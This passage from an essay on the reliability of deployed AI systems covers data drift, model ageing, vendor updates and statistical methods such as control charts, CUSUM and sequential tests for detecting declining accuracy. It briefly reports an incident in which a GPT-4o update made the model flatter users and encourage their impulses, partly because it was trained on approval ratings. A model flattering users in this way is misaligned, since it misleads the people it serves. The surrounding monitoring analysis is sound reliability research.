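If *s* and *c* are both 95%, accuracy is 95% however many fractures there are. With 300 fractures in a week instead of 100, the system reports 320 fractures instead of 140, and a report of "fracture" is right 89% of the time instead of 68%. In a quiet week with 20 fractures, the system reports only 68, and 28% of those reports are right. A doctor would have more reason to worry in the quiet week, even though the busy week's jump in reports looks alarming and the truth ratio for all readings is the same in both.

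The truth ratio does change if the system is better at one kind of X-ray than the other. A system that finds 77% of fractures and clears 97% of unbroken bones is also right on 950 X-rays in a week with 100 fractures. But it falls below the hospital's threshold when there are more than 350. (All these figures assume that the extra fractures are as easy to see as the usual ones.)

Sometimes the right answer for the same image changes, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose radiologists decide that tiny chips of bone, which they used to ignore, now count as fractures. Suppose also that 60 of the week's X-rays show such a chip and nothing else, and the system reports "no fracture" on 57 of them. Under the new definition, those 57 correct readings become errors and the other three become correct. The system's score drops from 950 to 896, below the threshold, although neither the images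 nor the model changed.

Medical categories often change in this way. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims from over 18 million American adults around the time a new edition of the standard disease codes was adopted. One in six diagnostic categories immediately became over 20% more or less common. A model that used those codes would have received different data the next day, although the patients' health had not changed.

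A system can also get new users or a new purpose. If surgeons started using the X-ray system to judge whether a fracture had healed, it might correctly report that a bone had been broken without telling them whether it had healed. Its truth ratio could be much lower for this task than for finding fractures, where it would stay at 95%.

New users may also prepare the inputs differently. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, surgical pen marks on the skin changed a commercial melanoma detector's specificity (the share of harmless cases it correctly cleared) by up to 40%. Dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark the skin at different rates, so the same program could be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. CC-Cruiser, a system for diagnosing cataracts, was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but under 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

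The system itself changes when its supplier installs an update or a fault develops in the computers that run it. An update to the X-ray system might make it better with adults and worse with children, or a fault might send some images to a badly configured server. The hospital could then check its images and patient records for drift and find none.

### How commonly models decline with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how often models get worse when nobody retrains them. They combined four standard types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, with 32 sets of dated records about weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated thousands of deployments, training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from a later date. Quality declined with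 age in 91% of the combinations. They had left out records with abrupt changes, so such changes cannot explain the result.

Their measure was a model's error on later data divided by its error at the time of training:

relative error = MSE(later) / MSE(at training).

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 2 means that this error has doubled, but the predictions may still be useful. At the start, the models accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error lowers a model's share from 90% to 80%, or from 70% to 40%. Similarly, if an X-ray system's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, its accuracy would still be far above the hospital's threshold, but if the rate went from 5% to 10%, its accuracy would be right at the threshold. The 91% therefore measures how often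 models got worse, whether or not they became unreliable.

Vela and colleagues argue that this ageing differs from drift in the data. Some models stayed accurate for years on data that clearly drifted. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show that a model can get worse over time without drift. An unaltered model still treats the same inputs in the same way, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs or their relation to the right answers change, perhaps too subtly to see in a chart. The more cautious conclusion is that the same drift harms some models much more than others.

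The decline is also not always steady. In some combinations, the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between the better and worse results widened. In others, the error rose and fell with the seasons, even where the original data showed no seasonal pattern. Similarly, a hospital's system might fall below 90% every winter and recover every spring without any repair.

A test on medical records gives results closer to a truth ratio. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and then applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. Eight extra errors per 100 would lower the truth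 ratio of the hospital's X-ray system from 95% to 87%, but the sepsis model had gone most of a decade without an update.

### Models in use when the pandemic began

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, write that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A patient with a fever might now have COVID-19 instead, and the model raised too many false alarms, which nurses were the first to complain about.

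*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert from the model on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of this increase came from a change in who was in hospital. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations and the sicker patients remained. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would have risen only to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day.

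The extra alerts may have correctly reflected more serious illness. Wong and colleagues note that over a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so the evidence that the alert became less reliable in Michigan is mainly the judgement of the staff who worked with it.

The alert may have been unreliable even before the pandemic. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* dates the patient records in the Michigan study to 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. An alert that is usually wrong can still usefully prompt a doctor to examine a patient, but it would not justify the doctor's believing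 that the patient has sepsis. The pandemic probably made an existing weakness harder to tolerate, whether or not it also made the model worse.

The demand and fraud models that failed in 2020 are clearer examples of decline, because they had worked before. Buijsman describes programs that accurately forecast how much stock businesses needed until people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had flagged unexpected purchases of garden equipment, but these purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud when buying habits changed.

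Suppose that in a normal month 20 cardholders' accounts show such a purchase, and thieves made 10 of those purchases. During the pandemic, 1,000 accounts show one in a month, but thieves still made only 10. The share of warnings based on the purchase that are correct falls from half to 1%. The program hasn't changed, and its earlier false alarms did not contribute to the decline. Buijsman gives no error rates for the real systems, so the size of their decline is unclear.

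### Language models that change under the same name

Companies often change language models while people are using them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They initially reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%.

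The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these tests measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could tell primes from non-primes. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running but didn't make the code wrong. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested equal numbers of primes and non-primes and found that accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed the fall partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

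The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less to a reliabilist than to someone measuring a model's intelligence. A person who asked the same question in the same words and believed the answer was using a less reliable process in June, even if different wording would have produced the right answer. The formatting marks don't show the same loss of reliability, since a programmer could delete them and use the code.

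Developers have since published explanations of several declines. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which is about the company's programming tool. The last row comes from Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report of a statement by the product lead of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

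| System | What was wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | An update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses | 24 to about 29 April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025; repairs began on 4 September and reached most platforms by 16 September |
| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | A wrong setting occasionally put stray characters in answers, such as Thai in English text | 25 August to 2 September 2025 at the latest |
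| Claude Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models | A software fault sometimes excluded the likeliest next token | From 25 or 26 August 2025 to 4 September for Haiku |
| Claude Code | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | After an idle hour, the tool kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code | An instruction to write less made the model worse at coding | 16 to 20 April 2026 |
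| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Instructions for older models misfired, an experiment made the model stop early or answer old messages, and some servers had wrong settings | OpenAI announced repairs on 12 September 2026; Sina gives no start dates |

Users were the first to notice Anthropic's problems in both years, and OpenAI made its repairs in September 2026 after users complained. The experiment in Codex affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 people. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

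Users' approval was probably part of the problem. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its trial with users before the launch relied on similar ratings, and a model can do well in such a trial by flattering people.

Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. InfoQ (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the instruction to write less. A broader test later showed a 3% drop. In an independent audit of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to reason less and to edit code before researching it. These were again changes in behaviour, but they closely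 matched the faults Anthropic found.

None of the companies published truth ratios from before and after a fault. Anthropic did report that the first 2025 fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, and that a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. A fault affecting 0.8% of readings would barely lower the accuracy of the hospital's X-ray system. Even if every affected reading were wrong, the system would still be right 94.2% of the time. If the fault affected 16% of readings, accuracy on those readings would have to fall below about 64% to bring overall accuracy below 90%.

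But the fault affected some users more than others, because a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If the faulty server were right on 65% of X-rays, the hospital's overall accuracy in the worst hour would be 90.2%, just above the threshold, while a doctor whose requests all went to that server would get 65% accuracy.

Accumulated wrong answers did not cause the decline in any of these incidents, so the companies could end most of them by undoing a change or correcting a setting, without having to clean years of training data.

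### Whether an updated system is still the same process

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all under the same name. If "believing GPT-4o" is one process, the first version's successes count in favour of the latest one, but if every update creates a new process, each version starts without a track record.

Neither answer works well. On accounts that identify a process by how the believer thinks, even replacing the whole model would leave the process the same. One could instead identify the process with a particular model, but Anthropic's faults were in the servers, settings and instructions around its models, so the same model gave worse answers. The time of use could be added to the process type, though Buijsman thinks this fits poorly with existing accounts, and someone would still have to decide which times to group together. If every detail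 of the system counted, changing the colour of a button would make the system's track record irrelevant.

The choice matters less if reliability is a propensity, because the old version's record is then only evidence about the new version, and evidence can carry over partly. The record is nearly as strong as before if engineers have only rearranged a menu, but much weaker if they have retrained the model.

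Adding the old version's record to the new one's could hide a decline, as a long cumulative record does, so it is better to run both versions on the same X-rays. When they give the same reading, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ by at most the share of X-rays on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20 of the 1,000 X-rays and the old version was right on 95%, the new one must be right on between 93% and 97%. This limit can be much looser for a small group. If all 20 disagreements were among the week's 100 children, accuracy for children could have fallen from 86% to 66%.

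A hospital can make this comparison only if it knows about the update and still has access to the old version. Until it has made the comparison, it could suspend its verdict that the system is reliable, as Durán recommends for face recognition when people start wearing masks. Users of GPT-4o had less chance to suspend their verdict in April 2025, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not actively announce it. Goldman's no-defeater clause would not count against a user who didn't know about the change. But if the update had made the process unreliable for that user's questions, the beliefs the process produced would still be unjustified.

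## Detecting a rise in errors when the right answers become known

Doctors may not know that a supplier has changed a model or that a scanner has developed a fault, but they can see the effect if someone finds out which readings were wrong. Suppose radiologists check all 1,000 of the week's readings by Friday evening. The errors they find are evidence about the system's propensity to be right, so the hospital can use them to test whether that propensity has fallen.

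Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, found few published reports of hospitals' experience with monitoring algorithms, although the Mayo Clinic has put 17 into its radiology practice since 2019.

### How much the error rate varies by chance

Chance alone makes the number of errors vary around 50 a week. If errors are independent, then for an error rate *p* and *n* readings, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is

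√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000) ≈ 0.69 percentage points.

A control chart plots the error rate each week and raises an alarm when the rate crosses a limit. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, places the default limits three standard deviations from the expected rate. Here the upper limit is 5% + 3 × 0.69%, or about 7.1%, so the hospital would investigate any week with 71 or more errors.

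If the counts followed a normal distribution, an unchanged system would cross that limit about once in 741 weeks. The true figure is closer to once in 400 weeks, because high counts are slightly more likely than the normal distribution implies, but the approximation is good enough for comparing charts.

If the error rate rises to 10%, the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. If it rises only to 6%, the chance of an alarm is about 8% a week, and the average delay is about 13 weeks.

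An alarm is evidence that the system has got worse, but the system may still be reliable. At 6% errors, it is right on 94% of X-rays, above the hospital's 90% threshold. It is still better to watch for any departure from 5% and, after an alarm, work out how far accuracy has fallen. If the hospital built its chart around 10% instead, so that an alarm meant accuracy was below the threshold, the limit would be 12.8%, and a system with 11% errors would take about 32 weeks to cross it.

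The hospital can check a sample of the readings instead of all of them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal. Sampling saves work but makes the chart less sensitive. If radiologists checked 100 random readings a week, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points and the upper limit 11.5%. A system whose accuracy had dropped to 90% would then set off the alarm in only about three weeks out of ten.

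### Adding up small excesses

The weekly chart is slow to notice a small rise because it judges each week separately. Three weeks in a row with 65 errors would be strong evidence of a problem, but none of them would cross the limit. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week. If *e*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t*, the hospital could calculate

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − 55)

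and investigate when *S* reaches 24. The number 55 is halfway between the 50 errors expected at 5% and the 60 expected at 6%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains that this halfway point gives the shortest average delay for a rise of the chosen size, compared with other charts that raise false alarms equally often.

In the following example, the error rate rises to 6% after the first week.

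| Week | Errors | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | 6 |
| 3 | 58 | 9 |
| 4 | 64 | 18 |
| 5 | 57 | 20 |
| 6 | 64 | 29 (alarm) |

The weekly chart would have raised no alarm, because no week had more than 64 errors. On average, the cumulative chart takes about five weeks to detect this rise, compared with 13 for the weekly chart, although both raise a false alarm about once in 741 weeks under the normal approximation.

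Lowering the limit lets the hospital detect a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table uses average run lengths from *XCHART Statement*, another SAS manual. They apply to a rise of 1.5 standard deviations, which is close to the hospital's rise from 5% to 6%.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43 | 2.7 |
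| 2.25 | 140 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 443 | 4.7 |
| 3.75 | 1,376 | 5.7 |
| 4.5 | 4,252 | 6.7 |

Allowing an average of one more week before detection makes false alarms about three times rarer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a week of extra errors. At 6%, the system makes ten more errors a week than it should, so a long delay may be tolerable. A long delay would not be tolerable for a larger rise, but larger rises are also detected sooner.

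The more often a system's error rate really rises, the more an alarm should lower a doctor's confidence in the system. If the error rate rises about once in 200 weeks and the chart gives a false alarm once in 741 weeks, roughly four in five alarms are genuine. If the system almost never changes, most alarms would be false.

The zero in the formula stops good weeks from offsetting later bad ones. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) discusses a simpler chart for surgeons that adds up observed minus expected complications without this floor at zero, and warns that good runs can hide poor ones. The hospital's cumulative truth ratio has the same problem.

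Cordier and colleagues also adjust for the mix of patients, since surgeons who treat the sickest patients should expect more complications. The same adjustment would help the hospital, whose system misreads 14% of children's X-rays and 4% of adults'. In a week with 300 children instead of 100, the system should make about 70 errors instead of 50, even if it reads each group as well as ever. An adjusted chart compares the week's errors with 70, so it raises no alarm. But patients still get 20 more wrong readings, so the hospital should keep the unadjusted figure too.

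Even a good chart depends on how carefully people find the errors. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* describes charts for an AI system that outlines organs for radiotherapy. The charts measure error by how much staff adjust the outlines. They flagged 3.0% of the outlines, compared with the 4.6% expected in theory. Staff also made smaller adjustments in routine use than during the first tests, although the difference was not statistically significant. The smaller adjustments could mean that staff had begun to trust the system too much, but according to the paper, it is more likely that they had taken extra care during the first tests. If radiologists became less careful in the same way, the hospital's chart would show an improvement even though the system had not changed.

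### Why repeated looks mislead

Instead of using a control chart, a manager might run an ordinary significance test every Friday to check whether the error rate is above 5%. If each test uses only that week's readings and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Testing all the readings so far each week slows the build-up of false alarms, because the weekly results overlap, but does not stop it. An ordinary test raises an alarm when the average is a fixed number of standard errors too high. The average varies by chance, so someone who checks often enough will eventually find it above that threshold even if errors have not risen. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a person who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis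 eventually.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the effect with simulated data whose true average never changed. When they checked an ordinary 10% test once, it gave false alarms about 10% of the time. When they checked it after each new result, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% among all the looks, for example 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and so on. The tenth look then gets only about 0.01%, so the test can hardly detect anything. A more even division helps but still wastes evidence, because it doesn't account for how much the tests overlap.

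Podkopaev and Ramdas instead used confidence bounds that hold at every moment at once. Their method calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate at launch and a lower bound on its error rate in use, which it updates as right answers arrive. It raises an alarm when

lower bound in use > upper bound at launch + tolerated increase.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. The hospital could replace the right-hand side with its own limit of 10% errors.

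This method measures harm directly, so it can ignore drift that does no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred, shifted or drew a zigzag over images of handwritten digits, then gave them to a network that reads such digits. Shifting a digit looks harmless to a person, but it was the only change that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm about all three changes.

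When the error rate drifts, however, their method tests the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long period of good performance.

### Betting that the system has failed

Newer methods usually describe a sequential test as a bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the error rate at each moment instead of the average so far. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. After *t* readings, the gambler's wealth is

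*M*ₜ = (1 + λ₁(*z*₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(*z*ₜ − ε)),

where *z* is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the size of each bet. The gambler must choose λ before seeing the result.

Suppose ε is the hospital's 10% and λ is always 5/9. A wrong reading multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and a right one by about 0.944. If exactly 10% of readings are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, which is 1, so the gambler expects to break even. If fewer are wrong, the gambler expects to lose.

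The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit at 20 would end with more than 1 unit on average, so the game would be favourable. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. In general, setting the alarm at 1/δ keeps that chance at or below δ.

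If the error rate is 15% from the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 250 readings, or a quarter of a week. But if the system first has a week with 5% errors, the gambler loses so much that it takes about 2,800 readings at 15% just to get back to 1.

Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by basing each bet on the results so far and betting nothing while the estimated error rate is below the limit. A late rise in errors still takes longer to detect, because the earlier good results keep the estimate low. Using only recent results speeds up detection, but Timans and colleagues warn that it makes false alarms more likely.

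In a test on satellite images of land use, a model was trained on 11 years of images and monitored on the next five. The method detected excessive error sooner than the other methods that controlled false alarms. A simple running average followed the true error rate well but gave too many false alarms.

The cumulative sum chart is closely related to this bet. In the version that Cordier and colleagues describe, each case adds the logarithm of a multiplier like the gambler's, and the total cannot fall below zero, which in effect gives a losing gambler fresh money. The chart therefore reacts quickly after a long good period, but it will also raise a false alarm sooner or later. A hospital that expects to use a system for years probably needs the quick reaction more than a guarantee covering all time, provided that it can investigate an occasional false alarm.

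Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to get a similar result from any sequential test by starting a new one every week and acting on the first alarm. If each test has at most a 1 in 741 chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms will be at least 741 weeks apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method, which on average detects larger rises in the model's loss sooner.

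A sequential test can also help to find the cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how strange each new case is compared with earlier ones, for example by how far the prediction was from the right answer. If the process has not changed, a new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier ones in strangeness. The gambler bets against this and wins if strange cases keep turning up.

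An ordinary version of this test may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as more young patients. *WATCH* gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new patients, so it can adapt to a mild change of this kind. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift, such as a new infection that is unusually severe in children. If both tests raise an alarm, the patients may have become too different from the earlier ones for reweighting to help.

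The guarantee against false alarms depends on the weights being right. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected their theory by adding an assumption missing from earlier versions. An alarm doesn't show that accuracy has dropped below a hospital's threshold, so the hospital would still need to count errors.

### Declines that an average hides

All these methods can miss a serious rise in errors in a small group if they track only the overall error rate. Suppose 50 of the week's 1,000 X-rays show elbows, and the error rate for elbows rises from 5% to 30% while the rate for the rest stays at 5%. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6.25%, because elbows make up just 5% of the X-rays.

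The weekly chart for all X-rays would take about seven weeks on average to raise an alarm. A separate chart for elbows, where 2.5 errors a week are expected, would raise an alarm at eight errors in a week. With 15 errors a week, it would almost certainly do so in the first week.

Separate charts produce more false alarms. The elbow chart would give one about every 300 weeks, so 20 such charts would together give one about every 16 weeks. The hospital could raise all the limits, but each chart would then be slower to detect a real rise in errors. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance for medical reasons, such as children or patients scanned on a new machine.

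*KAISEN* (2026) applies cumulative sums to a measure of fairness between patient groups and reports the detection delay and the time between false alarms. It calls this an initial probe rather than a validated tool for clinics, and notes that little similar work exists on clinical AI.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which group to watch. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor look for a failing group, decide where to look next from the results so far, and stop at any time. The hypothesis under test is that every group above a certain size meets the required accuracy. Each checked case multiplies the auditor's wealth by

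probability of the result if the group is failing / probability of the result at the required accuracy.

Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that accuracy for a group is only 70%. Each error then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 3 (0.3/0.1), and each correct reading multiplies it by 0.78 (0.7/0.9). If the group's accuracy is 70%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 cases on average. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

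The auditor may choose the groups freely but must draw cases from them at random. Someone who picked X-rays already known to be misread could make any system appear to fail.

Finding no failing group is much weaker evidence than finding one. It establishes the system's soundness only if the auditor's method would eventually find any failing group. An auditor who checked only wrists would never find the problem with elbows.

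### Errors too rare to count

A hospital may want to know that a rare grave error, such as reporting a broken wrist on a chest X-ray, happens less than once in 100,000 readings. If each reading has a probability *p* of such an error, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent readings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

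This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* trials without an error. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the hospital needs about 300,000 readings without a grave error, which would take nearly six years at 1,000 a week. If it finds one grave error in that time, it needs about 474,000 readings in total, without a second.

Some errors take even longer to rule out because they can occur in only a few patients. The system can miss a broken neck, for example, only in a patient who has one. If the hospital sees two such patients a week, it needs about three years without a miss to show that the system misses fewer than 1% of broken necks.

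Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how severe this limit is for software in aircraft and other settings where failure is dangerous. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it seems, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

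Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation to an upper bound. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

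Fixing faults as they appear gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause errors most often tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054, less than fourfold, while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence about the repaired program.

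Other evidence, such as a simple design or experience with similar products, can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it rarely justifies the very strong prior confidence needed to make up for missing trials. One practical response is to avoid relying on such low failure rates. They cite guidance for British nuclear plants that nobody should assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looks. Similarly, the hospital could have a radiologist check every suspected neck injury instead of trying to prove that the system almost never misses one.

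These numbers support part of Humphreys's worry about rare but serious errors. Even if the rate of a grave error rose tenfold, from one in 100,000 readings to one in 10,000, the hospital would wait about ten weeks on average for the first such error. Counting errors can't detect such a rise early, so the hospital has to investigate the cause of each grave error thoroughly.

### Repeated runs of an AI agent

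Repeated runs can show whether an AI agent fails at random or always fails the same tasks, as the analysis of METR's data did.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and calculated what they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average across tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the others, so it scores 1. The other completes every task in three runs out of five, so it scores 0.04.

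The two agents have the same truth ratio, but a user can learn to rely on the first for the six tasks it always completes. The second is not reliable on any task. A high score does not show that an agent is reliable, though, because an agent that always fails also scores 1. With only five runs, chance also raises the score, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

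The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents had to search the web and work with files in 165 tasks, and another 26 tasks simulated airline customer service. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader score, which also covered robustness and how well agents judged their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more.

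Agents coped well with technical faults such as failed connections, but many did worse when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A user who has seen an agent succeed with one wording therefore has less reason than they might think to expect success with another.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each. They also switched off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the models allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

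They recommend testing agents repeatedly over time. An organisation could run the same tasks several times each week and plot the success rate on a control chart. Because the tasks stay the same, harder requests cannot explain a fall in the success rate, as they might in the agent's everyday work. A fall too large for chance therefore points to a change in the agent or its tools. But fixed tasks cannot show whether users have started asking for things the agent does badly, so the organisation also has to check a sample of the agent's real work.

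How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on whether anyone checks the results. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can catch a failed run before it does harm, but if an unsupervised agent wrongly cancels a customer's booking, the customer may not find out until they get to the airport.

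## Detecting decline when the right answers are late or missing

Control charts work only if someone finds out which readings were wrong. A hospital whose radiologists checked all 1,000 X-rays every week would save little work by using an AI system. Ferrario and colleagues are similarly concerned that if better predictions depend on sustained monitoring, an AI system may merely move the burden onto the people who work with it. A hospital that cannot check every X-ray has to wait for the right answers, look for signs of decline that it can detect without them, or check a sample.

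### Why the answers are late, missing or misleading

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that a diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after a prediction, and that paying experts to label images can cost too much. Suppose the right answers arrive six weeks late and the X-ray system's accuracy suddenly drops from 95% to 85%. A weekly chart that would have raised an alarm after one week now raises it after seven. By then the system has misread about 1,050 X-rays instead of 150.

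Software can extract labels from doctors' notes more cheaply, but the notes can also change over time. Kore and colleagues cite research that found more negative language in the notes of obese patients. If a hospital began to treat more obese patients, the software might make more labelling mistakes, and the AI system's measured accuracy would shift even though the system itself had not changed.

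Some kinds of error are discovered more often than others. Suppose a radiologist re-examines every X-ray that the system calls a fracture, but the hospital learns of a missed fracture only if the patient returns in pain, which happens in two out of five cases. In a normal week of 1,000 X-rays, with 45 false alarms and 5 missed fractures, the hospital records 47 errors instead of 50, which hardly matters. If the system starts missing 60 fractures a week, its accuracy falls to 89.5%, below the hospital's threshold, but the hospital records only 69 errors and calculates an accuracy of 93.1%.

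A recorded outcome can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose another system warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 80 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 40 of the 80. The hospital records 40 deteriorations, so the warnings seem to have been right 40% of the time instead of 80%. If the doctors improve and prevent 60, the figure falls to 20%, and the hospital might switch the system off even though its warnings were helping more patients.

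Records alone aren't enough to judge whether a warning was correct once clinicians have acted on it, because they don't include what would have happened without the warning. Someone has to estimate that, for example by asking the clinicians and reading the charts, as Colacci and colleagues did for CHARTwatch. An X-ray reading is easier to score in this respect, because it doesn't change whether the bone is broken.

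### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Since the right answers are usually unavailable when a monitor has to decide whether something has changed, many monitors rely on the inputs alone, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains. The hospital could compare this month's X-rays with those from launch. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so a neural network called an autoencoder first compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. A common way to compare two sets of such lists is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

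MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new images.

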